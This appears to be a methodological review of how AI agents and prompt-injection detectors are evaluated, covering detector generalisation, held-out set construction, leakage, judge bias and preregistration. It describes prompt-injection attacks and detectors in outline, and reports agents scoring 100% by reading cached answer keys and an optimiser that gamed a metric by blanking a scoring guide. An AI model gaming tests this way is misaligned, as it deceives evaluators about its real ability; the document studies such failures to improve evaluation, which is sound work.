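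The difference between the sets also undermines one of the paper's own comparisons. The paper tests some language models as the judge on the held-out runs and others on the paired runs, but lists the results together. On the paired runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini have similar false-positive rates, at 38.3% and 36.4% respectively, with GPT-4.1-mini using its usual prompt. GPT-4.1-mini looks far better in the list because its rate there, 5.6%, comes from the held-out runs.

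### Prompt-injection detectors outside their home benchmark

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a calendar entry or a product name. Developers often screen each tool output with a small classifier and pick the classifier by its benchmark score. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested whether those scores carry over to the text that agents actually see.

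Liu ran fifteen released detectors and two general-purpose language models on three benchmarks. One, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. Liu built the other two from the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and TAU-bench by replaying the correct tool calls for each task, once in a clean environment and once with an attack in place, and counted an output as injected if it differed between the two replays. The main measure was recall at the threshold where a detector flags 1% of harmless outputs.

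The training data for PIGuard, the best detector on BIPIA, included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. It contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and none from the test half. When Liu removed this overlap by scoring PIGuard only on test-half attacks, its recall fell from 97.9% to 95.1%. Its recall on AgentDojo was 2.1%.

Removing the copied attacks lowered PIGuard's score by less than 3 points, while moving to another benchmark lowered it by 93. The small drop does not show that BIPIA's test half is a fair test, because the same generator produced the attacks in both halves, and they are inserted into the same kinds of email and table. Liu's restriction also left the harmless text unchanged, although 31% of BIPIA's clean emails appear in PIGuard's training data. The problem is training contamination in a broad sense, where a model has learned a benchmark's style as well as some of its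 cases.

The rankings of detectors changed too. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for the same order, with 0 for no relation. For detection rates, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so a pair of detectors was about as likely to swap places as to keep them. Between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and TAU-bench, τ was 0.28, which is not distinguishable from zero with only fifteen detectors. The detector Prismor caught 72% of the injections on AgentDojo and 15% on TAU-bench, while Sheltron went from 20% to 95%. False-positive rates at the default threshold were steadier, with a τ of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. A team could use results from one agent benchmark to predict which detectors raise too many false alarms on the other, but not which ones catch attacks.

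How far PIGuard's performance fell depends on the measure. At its default threshold, it caught 93% of injections on BIPIA and 73% on AgentDojo, but on AgentDojo it also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.83. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate magnifies the fall because the threshold depends on only the six or so highest-scoring of AgentDojo's 585 harmless outputs. One general-purpose model had a recall of 55% on this set, with a confidence interval of 27% to 75%. Liu also chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the evaluation, and notes that this favours the detectors.

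One of Liu's comparisons holds the type of case constant. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in TAU-bench, but only as short prompts, never inside a tool output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so familiarity with the wording gave no visible advantage. With only nine new attacks, though, a difference of ten points could go undetected.

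### An agent that searched 661 times

People did the tuning in the detector studies, but an agent did it in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, had to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one. The plain average of the forecasts is known to be hard to beat. The agent wrote a rule for combining the forecasts, ran a fixed scoring program, read the log of earlier attempts and tried again. It kept each change that lowered the error over 65 quarters ending in 2016.

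Shin ran this search three times from the same starting point, for a total of 661 attempts. He assembled the data for the next 36 quarters, 2017 to 2025, only after the searches had finished, and then scored the final rules on them. He later repeated the evaluation on a separately built dataset that used newer versions of the official figures. The table gives each rule's error divided by that of the plain average, so a value below 1 means the rule had a smaller error than the average.

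| Rule | Search period | Holdout | Holdout, rebuilt data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, run 1 (232 attempts) | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.946 |
| Agent, run 2 (228 attempts) | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.808 |
| Agent, run 3 (201 attempts) | 0.808 | 1.089 | 0.962 |
| Best earlier averaging method | 0.916 | 0.974 | 0.968 |
| Earlier LASSO method, settings chosen in hindsight | 0.930 | 1.065 | 1.021 |

Runs 1 and 2 each kept about two fifths of their improvement over the plain average and still beat the earlier methods. On the original data, Run 3 lost all of its improvement, as did the LASSO method, which drops some forecasters and evens out the weights of the rest. Shin and a co-author had published the LASSO method in 2019 with settings chosen after seeing the results, so improvements found by people can also fail to carry over.

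These results are weaker than they look. With 36 quarters, none of the three rules differs significantly from the plain average. Small revisions to the data also change the result for run 3, which beats the average on the rebuilt dataset, but only because of the four pandemic quarters of 2020. Without them, it is about 20% worse than the average. The language model may also have learned about the holdout years during training, which would contaminate the test. Shin calls the holdout a guardrail rather than proof.

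Which rules would hold up on the holdout would have been hard to guess from the rules themselves. The final rule from run 1 held up, even though it looks like a clear case of overfitting: it weights each forecaster by its recent error raised to the power −14, which the agent chose after trying powers from 2 to 20. Late in run 2, the agent added a correction for the latest forecast error, which provided most of the improvement in both periods. Late in run 3, it blended in a second method that helped during the search but hurt on the holdout.

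The plain average has no settings to overfit, but its error still rose from 1.50 in the search period to 2.98 in the holdout. Without the 2020 quarters, its holdout error was 1.12. Run 2 had a much lower error than the plain average on the same holdout quarters. Without that comparison, run 2 would look like a complete failure, because its error tripled from 0.77 to 2.42.

### Separating tuning from a change in the cases

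Tuning on thousands of photographs accounted for a drop of only a fraction of a point, while StaticGuard's false-positive rate rose by 59 points on new templates. One reason may be that a large collection of photographs is varied, so a quirk of one image affects little else, whereas a quirk of a template recurs in every run built from it. Another may be that a text pattern can be written to match or avoid a single phrase, while a learning rate affects how a model treats every image and is therefore hard to fit to particular ones. The studies don't show which reason matters more, because no one has tuned both kinds of system on both kinds of case. LLMJudge's improvement also shows that part of StaticGuard's rise may have nothing to do with tuning.

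To isolate the effect of tuning, a study has to vary whether a system was tuned on a set of cases while keeping the cases the same. Fregonara and colleagues did this with random splits, which work for photographs. Random splits work less well for templated runs because they put runs from the same template in both the tuning and held-out sets, which hides any overfitting to the templates.

An easy partial remedy is to score an untuned system on both sets and treat the change in its score as the change in difficulty, as Shin could do with the plain average. This assumes that the new cases are harder or easier for every system alike. StepShield shows that this assumption can fail badly for detectors. An untuned language model might have scored higher on the new runs, and subtracting its change would then have made StaticGuard's overfitting look larger than the raw 59 points.

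A crossed design avoids that assumption. The team divides its templates at random into groups A and B and develops the same kind of detector twice, once on each group. It then scores both versions on both groups. If $F_{XY}$ is the false-positive rate of the version tuned on group $X$ and scored on group $Y$, the effect of tuning is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(F_{BA}-F_{AA})+(F_{AB}-F_{BB})\right].$$

Each bracket compares two versions on identical cases, so differences in difficulty cancel. Suppose the version tuned on A flags 20% of clean runs in A and 60% in B, while the version tuned on B flags 30% in A and 50% in B. The first version's rate is 40 points higher in B than in A. By the formula, only 10 of those points come from tuning, and the other 30 come from group B being harder.

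Those 10 points would still combine two effects, fitting the particular runs and fitting their templates. Testing each version on fresh runs from the same templates separates the two, because a version that does well on its own runs but worse on the fresh ones has fitted the runs. Each version also needs a developer who hasn't seen the other group, because someone who has spent a week on the clean runs in A can't forget them when writing patterns for B.

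## How held-out case sets for agents are built and protected

Before researchers set cases aside, they have to decide what "unseen" should mean, which depends on what they want to claim about the system. For example, a run may be new to a detector that was developed using fifty other runs of the same task, and a task may be new to an agent that was built for the website where the task takes place.

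### What has to be unseen

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels of generality that a benchmark can aim for. They argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out cases should differ from the cases its developers worked with. They sorted 33 agent benchmarks by level and counted how many had a suitable holdout.

| What the benchmark should measure | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
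|---|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | US grade-school maths problems | More cases of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task as conditions change | Booking a flight on a site that changes its layout | Cases from changed conditions | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain | Web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in any domain | Web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Only eight of the 33 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, even counting those whose developers had only said they intended to add one. Seventeen had no holdout and no announced plan for one. Classifying the benchmarks involved some guesswork, because many developers hadn't made clear which level of generality they were aiming for. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, describes the same ambiguity in claims about how well agents generalise.

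Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the problem using WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites such as Reddit and GitLab. An agent called STeP led the leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for particular tasks. To open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. That works until the site changes its address format. If a task had 30 such steps, each with a 2% chance of breaking, the agent would fail 45% of the time.

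STeP's design suits its developers' goal, which was to combine procedures for tasks known in advance, and Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse them of cheating. The score is misleading only when read as a measure of how well the agent handles the web in general. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP to do drastically worse on new websites, but they didn't test this. They want benchmark designers to take responsibility for preventing shortcuts, since that is much easier than inspecting every agent.

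*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends splitting by environment as well as by task, ideally with different websites in the held-out set. On WebArena, that could mean keeping one of its six websites out of development. The result would depend heavily on which site the researchers picked.

### Keeping related runs together

Detector studies usually have many recorded runs of each task. Dividing these runs at random puts nearly every task on both sides of the split, so a detector can score well by recognising tasks. The same problem arises with templated runs.

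Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how the split between training and test data affects an attack detector's results. The detector, which later work calls MCPShield, looks for attacks in the calls an agent makes through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. The main dataset has 4,402 runs of 80 tasks, and in 3,797 of them an attacker had altered the arguments of a tool call, the tool's reply or both. Zavrak trained the same detector with a random split and with a task-disjoint split, which keeps all runs of a task on the same side and holds out 16 tasks for testing.

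One version of the detector used only metadata: the name of each tool, the length of its reply and a number computed from the arguments. Its AUROC was 0.898 with the random split and 0.640 with the task-disjoint split. The AUROC of a version that used the text of the arguments and replies dropped from 0.992 to 0.891.

According to Zavrak, tool names reveal the task because different tasks use different tools. Knowing the task helps a detector if attacks are more common on some tasks than on others. Suppose 95% of the runs of a calendar task and 60% of the runs of a file task contain attacks. With equal numbers of runs, a detector that ranks every calendar run above every file run has an AUROC of 0.75, even though it uses no evidence of the attacks themselves.

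The exact size of the drop is uncertain because scores vary a lot depending on which 16 tasks are used for testing. Zavrak reports the same average of 0.640 for a second network design, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three splits, so the standard error of the average is about 0.06.

Another dataset showed no such drop. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a simple classifier that only counted tool calls had an AUROC of 0.777 on familiar tasks and 0.788 on unseen ones. This fits Zavrak's explanation, because all tasks in a domain of that dataset share one set of tools, so the tool names reveal much less about the task. A task-disjoint split is still the safer default, since a team can't easily tell in advance which situation it is in and the only drawback is some lost precision.

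Splitting by task still leaves other shortcuts. Eight language models produced the clean runs in Zavrak's main dataset, but a single model produced all the attacked ones, so a detector that reads text may partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify the model but couldn't rule out that text could, so even 0.891 may be too high. Mixing sources can add a similar shortcut. Zavrak tested a combined dataset that included 832 clean runs from a source with no attacked runs. One detector scored 0.971 on the mixture, compared with 0.917 and 0.762 on the two main datasets separately, but Zavrak cautions that the detector may have learned to recognise the sources.

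It may also be right to split cases by type of attack. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) divides attacks into seven families and holds out one at a time, removing it from the training data and from the examples in the prompts of language-model detectors. The researchers also hold out the clean runs from the same machines, since a detector trained on those runs might recognise the attack runs by their machine.

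If researchers create artificial training examples from real ones before setting the test data aside, reworded copies of test items can end up in the training set. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) avoided this by setting its test data aside first.

### From draft to frozen set

Xiao (2026), in *ClawProBench*, documents how a set of 68 held-out tasks came about. The tasks resemble office work: the agent receives some files and has to produce an answer in a fixed format, which a program checks. The set took shape in five steps:

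1. Xiao drafted batches of candidate tasks based on workplace-like requests.
2. Automatic checks confirmed that the scoring programs ran, and Xiao tested them on prepared standard answers.
3. A panel of six models attempted the candidates.
4. Xiao revised or removed tasks that were broken, ambiguous or noisy, along with tasks that were too easy for the panel or that all six models failed in the same way.
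5. A named and dated list fixed the remaining tasks and their answer formats.

In the fourth step, Xiao preferred tasks on which the models disagreed, so the 68 tasks are a calibrated selection, not a random sample of office work. Xiao calls them a "diagnostic stress set". This selection can change a model's score. Suppose every model on the panel passes the same 50 of 100 drafts and fails the same 10, and only the other 40 stay in the set. A new model that passes the 50 easy drafts and half of the 40 passes 70% of the drafts but scores 50% on the final set.

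This kind of selection also treats models on the panel differently from models outside it. A task stays in the set if only one panel model failed it, but it is dropped as too easy if every panel model solved it, even if an outside model would have failed. Dropping the tasks that the whole panel failed also removes those on which a later, stronger model could have done better.

To freeze a set, researchers usually record a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so anyone who has the original hash can check whether the file has changed. To show when the hash was made, researchers also need a dated record of it that someone else keeps.

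Researchers should freeze the scoring programs and run settings as well as the cases. Xiao ties each result to hashes of the tasks and scoring programs, and records the time limits, the retry rules and the version of the runtime, the software that carries out the agent's actions. The runtime can affect results substantially. When Xiao had the same models attempt the 68 tasks in three runtimes, with three attempts per task, the number of tasks a model passed on every attempt varied by up to 13 between runtimes.

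A hash also locks in any mistakes, so the scoring code needs testing on both good and bad answers before the freeze. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of software closer to reference ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings, and the scoring code silently filled in a 3 for each missing one. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program kept the rewrite. Testing the scoring code on a single unreadable reply would have exposed the fault.

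Teams discover some broken cases only after seeing the results. A team that wrote a removal rule beforehand, such as dropping any case whose reference solution fails its own tests, can apply it without regard to which system benefits. The plan should also state how many attempts each case gets and how they determine the score. On Xiao's holdout, agents passed 66% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 29% on all three, so a team could more than double its reported pass rate by choosing between these measures afterwards.

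### Feedback from development cases only

Developers who use a held-out set need another source of feedback to improve their system. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which coding agents create or improve other agents. It has 25 assignments with 150 development cases, which provide feedback, and 365 held-out cases. The coding agent, called the builder, receives a written requirement and the development cases. It can submit versions of its work for scoring on those cases until it runs out of time or submissions.

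In ten of the assignments, the builder creates an agent from scratch, and the evaluators then freeze everything in the builder's workspace. In another ten, the builder extends an existing agent, and the evaluators freeze the last version that passed the acceptance checks. In the remaining five, the builder improves an agent's score on an existing benchmark, and the evaluators freeze the version with the best development score. After verifying that neither the frozen agent nor its software environment has changed, they run the agent in isolation on the held-out cases. The held-out cases and the rules for scoring them never enter the builder's workspace.

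In the assignments to create an agent, runs that finished development with a score of 90 or more out of 100 averaged only 9.9 on the held-out cases.

Overfitting explains only part of this gap. Each of these assignments has two development cases, which cover a small part of the requirement, and six held-out cases, some of which test written requirements that the development cases leave out. A builder that ignored those requirements would fail those held-out cases even if it had never tuned to the development cases. Choosing runs by their high development scores also widens the gap, because some of those scores are high partly by luck (the winner's curse). The split fairly tests whether the builder delivered what the customer asked for, but it doesn't isolate overfitting the way a random split of similar cases would. The five improvement assignments come closer to that, because their development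 and held-out cases come from the same pool.

The benchmark is weaker in its use of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several roles. The model drafted the material for the assignments, which Wang and colleagues then checked and revised. It also competed as a builder and judged the agents that builders had created from scratch. As a judge, it might favour work resembling its own, and hiding the held-out cases does not prevent that.

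### How held-out cases leak

Agents can sometimes find the answers in their working environment. In one system Wahi describes, agents with a true pass rate of 68% scored 100% by reading cached answer keys. Wahi now runs agents in sealed-off environments without these files. The test sets also include "canary" cases that no agent can pass legitimately, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

Held-out labels are harder to protect when agents have internet access. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) give agents millions of unlabelled items, such as documents that may or may not be machine-written, and ask for a label for each. Only the labels are secret. Because the agents have internet access and the datasets are public, all traffic goes through a program that blocks the sites hosting the datasets. The program also blocks models trained directly on the labels,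 because an agent that downloaded one would get most of the answers without opening the dataset. The list of blocked sites could have gaps, so Sonthalia and colleagues also had a language model audit every run for signs of contamination.

Copied text is easier to look for because a program can search for long strings that appear in both the training data and the benchmark, like the attack texts in PIGuard's training data. But such searches miss reworded copies and can miss different cases made from one template.

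Scores on held-out cases also leak information. Wahi's prompt optimiser diagnoses failures and proposes changes using only training cases. Each round, it also computes a single pass rate on the held-out set, and it raises a warning if the training pass rate rises but the held-out rate doesn't. One pass rate is little information, but the majority vote among coin flips needed no more than that per round. A developer who abandons a change because of the warning is using the held-out set to tune.

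*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies when one agent can skip waiting for another's message without changing its answer. The paper labels its data by degree of exposure. Development data are questions that the researchers observed during the study. Held-out data are questions that the particular pair of agents under test had never used. Sealed data stayed untouched until a frozen version of the method ran on them.

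These labels help in weighing the paper's two main confirmatory tests, for which the researchers fixed every rule in advance. In one, a system of three agents skipped a message on 39.9% of sealed questions and kept 12.55 of the 12.80 points of accuracy that the messages added. In the other, a pair of agents skipped 68.4% of messages on held-out questions and kept the whole gain. The evidence for the second result is weaker, although the result itself looks better, because other pairs may already have used questions that are "held-out" by this definition, and the researchers may have learned from the results.

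Li and colleagues also froze the plans for thirteen additional settings before generating any outcomes, and committed to reporting all of them. This guards against reporting only the settings that worked, but it doesn't make the questions less familiar. The labels also don't cover training contamination, which is possible even for sealed questions because the study uses public benchmarks.

### How many cases to hold out

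A small held-out set can be nearly useless even if none of its cases have leaked. Wahi's test suites have between 9 and 100 cases, mostly fewer than 20, so holding out a fifth of a typical suite gives a held-out set of only three or four cases. Wahi found that rerunning an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case, but in a held-out set of four, one case changes the score by 25 percentage points.

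The overfitting warning also becomes unreliable at this size. Suppose a prompt change fixes 10% of all cases and breaks none. This is a real improvement, so it should not trigger the warning. But if the held-out set contains none of the fixed cases, the training score rises and the held-out score does not change, which triggers the warning. For $n$ held-out cases, this happens with probability $0.9^n$.

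| Held-out cases | One case in points | Standard error of a 70% pass rate (points) | Chance of a false warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 22.9 | 66% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 16.2 | 43% |
| 20 | 5 | 10.2 | 12% |
| 50 | 2 | 6.5 | 0.5% |

With four held-out cases, a developer who trusted the warning would discard two thirds of such improvements. Even twenty cases, though usually enough to show that something improved, are too few to measure by how much.

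The number of runs can greatly overstate how much information a test set contains. With $m$ runs of each task and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results of runs of the same task, $n$ runs carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

unrelated ones. Zavrak's data have about 55 runs per task, so 16 test tasks supply about 880 runs. If the correlation were 0.2, they would be worth only about 75 unrelated runs. More runs of the same tasks would barely help, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 80 unrelated runs. Adding tasks would help much more.

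Size also limits what researchers can learn by comparing benchmarks. Xiao ranked 29 models on the 68 held-out tasks and on a separate profile of 102 tasks, and found a rank correlation of 0.18. The 95% interval runs from −0.23 to 0.54, so the rankings could be unrelated or agree moderately well.

### A frozen judge and a changing agent

When no program can score the output, the frozen part of an evaluation includes a judge model and its prompt. Even with both fixed, the judge may make different mistakes on a new agent's output than on the old agent's, so the two agents' scores may not be comparable.

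Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the judges' verdicts could be compared with the projects' own tests. Three language models judged patches from 35 publicly released versions of one coding agent. Li chose 20 pairs of versions in advance, each with an older and a newer one, for a total of 60 comparisons across the three judges. In 32 of them, Li detected that part of the judge's error came from treating the two versions differently. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated a clear improvement that the tests could not establish.

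The arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose both versions solve 60% of the tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct patches from each. It also accepts 20% of the old version's failed patches but 35% of the new version's, perhaps because they look more convincing. The judged success rates are

$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.20=62\%$$

for the old version and

$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.35=68\%$$

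for the new one. The judge reports a gain of six points when there is none. Li found this pattern in the data: among patches that failed the tests, the judges accepted more from stronger agents. The same pattern appeared in a follow-up with eight configurations of a different coding agent, but on the same 250 tasks, so it may not hold for other tasks.

Correcting the judge's scores with error rates measured on the old version can make the comparison between versions less accurate. The usual correction subtracts the false acceptance rate and divides by the difference between the true and false acceptance rates, here 90% − 20% = 70%. This puts the old version at its true 60% but the new one at (68 − 20)/70 = 68.6%, so the false gain grows from 6 points to 8.6. In Li's data, this kind of correction raised the typical error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of that increase comes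 from noise in the estimated error rates, which the division also magnifies.

Some teams monitor a judge by having it periodically rescore the same labelled outputs. This shows whether the judge has changed, but not whether it makes new mistakes on a new agent's output, which isn't in the monitored set. Li recommends labelling a sample of current outputs from both versions of the agent on the same tasks. Once a team has those labels, the judge's verdicts add little. With 80 labelled tasks, including the verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%.

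### Secrecy and outside checking

Kapoor and colleagues advise benchmark developers to consider keeping test sets secret, but they found several faults in existing benchmarks because those benchmarks were public. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often an agent can post, so posting tasks are more likely to fail when they run one after another. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, lacks example tests for three of them. Some agent developers dropped those problems and others wrote the missing tests, yet leaderboards listed their scores side by side.

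People screened SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for quality, and publishing the tasks let anyone inspect them. It also exposed them to the training contamination that led OpenAI to recommend a different set. Screening didn't make the scoring perfect either. Li cites several studies that found noise in SWE-bench's test-based scoring, and so treats the test results as a reference standard rather than the truth. This noise affects Li's own findings, because a judge that accepts a correct patch is counted as mistaken if a faulty test rejects it. Stronger agents may write more such patches, which could explain part of the rise in false acceptances.

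Faulty tests can also hide contamination. If the tests in 50 of the 500 tasks rejected every correct solution except the original one, an agent that solved every task in its own way would score 90%, while one that had memorised the original patches could score 100%. Only someone who had read the tests would know that scores above 90% were suspicious.

A team can keep its cases secret and still allow some checks. It can publish the set's hash when it freezes the set, let an independent reviewer read the cases in confidence, and release them once the set is retired. Xiao's protocol provides for staged release, exposure labels, and a record of retirement. Releasing retired cases lets outsiders check old scores without compromising the next test, provided the team has by then written new cases rather than just reworded the old ones.

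## What a preregistered plan fixes, and the dispute over its value

Held-out cases stop a team from fitting its system to the test, but the team can still decide afterwards what to measure and which runs to count. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier research on social media. With one dataset and one model, researchers could predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten reposts. When they predicted the number of reposts instead, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. The yes-or-no task is easier because few posts get ten reposts, so a model that always answers "no" is nearly always right. A researcher could try both tasks on the development data, report only the better-looking one and still use the test set only once.

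The bargaining experiments mentioned earlier have no test set, which leaves researchers even more choices. They could measure the final price, the number of offers or the share of negotiations that end in a deal. Before they have any results, they need to choose a measure and decide what to do with runs where the agent refuses to bargain.

### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro tested how far such choices can move a result, using the example of anchoring, which is people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. For example, people usually guess a greater length for a river if they are first asked whether it is longer than 5,000 kilometres than if they are asked about 500. To see whether language models do the same, Vaccaro combined the options in this table in every possible way, which gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment.

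| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt | Human-like persona, incentive for accuracy, none |
| Distance of the anchor | High, medium, low |
| Delivery of the anchor | Comparative, embedded, incidental |
| Estimation question | Five questions |
| Outliers | Include, exclude |

Each version produced an anchoring index, usually defined as the change in the estimate divided by the change in the anchor. An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and 1 means the estimates move as far as the anchor does. Studies of people typically find values of 0.3 to 0.6. Vaccaro's results ranged from negative values, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1. Depending on which versions they reported, researchers could conclude that language models anchor as people do, don't anchor, or do the opposite.

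Some of this spread may be real, since some models may anchor more strongly than others, and some questions may allow more anchoring. Vaccaro doesn't report how much each choice contributes, and she presents the simulation as an illustration rather than a study of anchoring. Only the outlier rule applies to data the researchers already have, so the 2,430 versions are 1,215 experiments, each analysed in two ways. The other choices need new runs, but a researcher who dislikes a result can change the prompt and get another within minutes.

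Selective reporting can also make a result look robust. Suppose each model has a one-in-three chance of showing the effect. If researchers name three models in advance, all three will show it about 4% of the time. If they test six and report only those that show it, they will have at least three to report 32% of the time. Readers would see the same claim of consistent results across three models in either case.

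### The fields of a plan

Vaccaro's template lists what researchers should record before they collect data. The table fills it in for an invented study. A team wants to know whether adding three worked examples to a detector's prompt helps it catch bad runs. Detector A uses the plain prompt, and detector B uses the one with examples. The team has 240 recorded runs, each of a different task, and half of the runs are bad. It has not yet run either detector on them.

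| Field | Entry in the invented plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | B catches a larger share of the bad runs than A |
| Model | Exact version name, API version and dates of access; the same model for both detectors |
| Prompts | Full text of both, including the three examples |
| Sampling settings and budget | Temperature 0; at most 1,000 tokens; 60-second limit; one retry, only after a connection error |
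| Labels and judge | Two people label each run and a third settles disagreements; a judge model, with version and prompt attached, decides only whether a flag names the right step |
| Exclusions | None; a refusal or unreadable reply counts as no flag |
| Primary outcome | Recall on the 120 bad runs, with thresholds set on development cases |
| Test and decision rule | Exact McNemar test, which uses only the bad runs that one detector catches and the other misses; call B better if p < 0.05 and B flags at most five more good runs than A |
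| Exploratory analyses | Recall by type of failure; share of flags that name the right step |
| Robustness | Repeat with one other named model and report the result whatever it is |
| Pilot history | Eleven versions of B's prompt and two models, tried on 60 development runs |
| Staged rule | If A catches more than 90% of bad runs in a pilot on 30 separate runs, use the harder reserve set |
| Sharing and attestation | Publish all replies and code; confirm that neither detector has processed the 240 runs |

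A family name such as "GPT-4" isn't enough for the model field, because it covers several versions. Even a fixed version name may not guarantee fixed behaviour, so Vaccaro also encourages researchers to archive every input and output. For a model with downloadable weights, they should record the hash of the weights file and any quantisation (rounding of the weights to save memory). The plan has to give the prompts verbatim, because small changes in format can change the answers. It should also state the token limit, since an agent with a higher limit may adopt a different strategy.

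The exclusion rule can decide the result. Suppose B returns an unreadable reply on 10 of the 120 bad runs and catches 88 of the other 110. A catches 84 of the 120, including 77 of those 110. If the team drops the ten unreadable runs, B leads by 80% to 70%. Under the plan, which counts them as misses, B leads by 73% to 70%. Either rule would be defensible if the team chose it beforehand.

Vaccaro asks for the pilot history because a team may have chosen its final prompt because it produced the result the team wanted. She doesn't regard prompt development as misconduct, but readers need to know how many versions came before the final one. Staged rules let a team change the design in response to pilot results, but only in ways it wrote down before the pilot. In her example, researchers add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20% and switch to harder items if it exceeds 90%. If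 there are several primary tests, the plan would also name a correction for multiple comparisons, such as Holm's.

The plan should also cover any reading of transcripts. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) suggests preregistration questions for natural language processing (NLP) studies, including a set for error analysis. These cover which errors the researchers expect, how they will sample outputs, how many people will judge them and whether the error categories are fixed. A team that reads failed agent runs could answer the same questions, which would make it easier to tell a surprising failure from one the team went looking for.

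### Plans for a system still under development

A team that is still building a detector can't specify it fully at the start, so Hofman and colleagues divide registration into two forms. In the first, completed before training, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data split, the metrics and the baselines. They then develop the model freely on training and validation data. In the second, completed before opening the test set, they record the finished model, any changes to the first form and whether they have ever had access to the test data. For a prompted detector, researchers would complete the first form before tuning the prompt and the second after freezing the detector.

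Hofman and colleagues tried this with six PhD students in 90-minute sessions. Each student had to use a 2016 survey, with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors, to predict depression in teenagers. Before the session, the students received training data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could inspect each variable without learning which predicted depression.

Several students would probably have tried both classification and regression if the form hadn't required them to choose one. Another registered a plan to replace missing values with the mean and later decided that the mode was better, but kept the mean because of the registration. A plan can hold people to a choice they no longer think is best, though this student could have reported a change on the second form. When the researchers asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six students described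 going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result. They had already used a procedure meant to prevent this, so the forms may need more explanation than a short session allows. All but one student saw benefits in the procedure. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether registration made the final scores more accurate.

### PREP-Eval and registered reports

For whole evaluation projects, Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, published a protocol in 2026, aimed especially at small and medium-sized teams without an established procedure. It has six phases:

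1. **Goals and objectives.** The team states why it is evaluating the system and what would count as success.
2. **Evaluation design.** It chooses its methods and specifies the analysis.
3. **Project plan.** It sets out the timeline and resources, then registers everything decided so far.
4. **Data collection.** It runs pilots and then the full evaluation.
5. **Data analysis.** It explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks the assumptions.
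6. **Conclusions and review.** It writes a final report that explains every deviation and files it with the original registration.

The registration can be public or private. Carro and colleagues accept any deviation that the team can explain clearly, and their protocol allows the team to adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the data. Such a change may be sensible, but explaining it doesn't make the new analysis confirmatory. If a server crash spoils ten runs, the team can drop them before seeing any scores and the main test is still confirmatory. But if the team drops them after seeing that they lowered its detector's score, readers need to know that. A useful record of a deviation therefore gives the date of the change and what the team had seen by then.

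Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six use cases. One, an evaluation of a customer-service agent, stops at the registration. Another goes through all six phases and concerns red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, here by looking for prompts that make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produce false statements at a high rate. Carro and colleagues argue that red-teaming should estimate a risk from the probability and impact of failures rather than collect as many failures as possible. The testers would then have to plan how to derive that estimate from the failures they find.

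Five of the six use cases rework existing studies, and the other is hypothetical. They show that evaluators can fill in the forms, but they can't show whether registering early changes what evaluators report. Carro and colleagues advise against using the protocol for work with very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and routine evaluations with settled methods.

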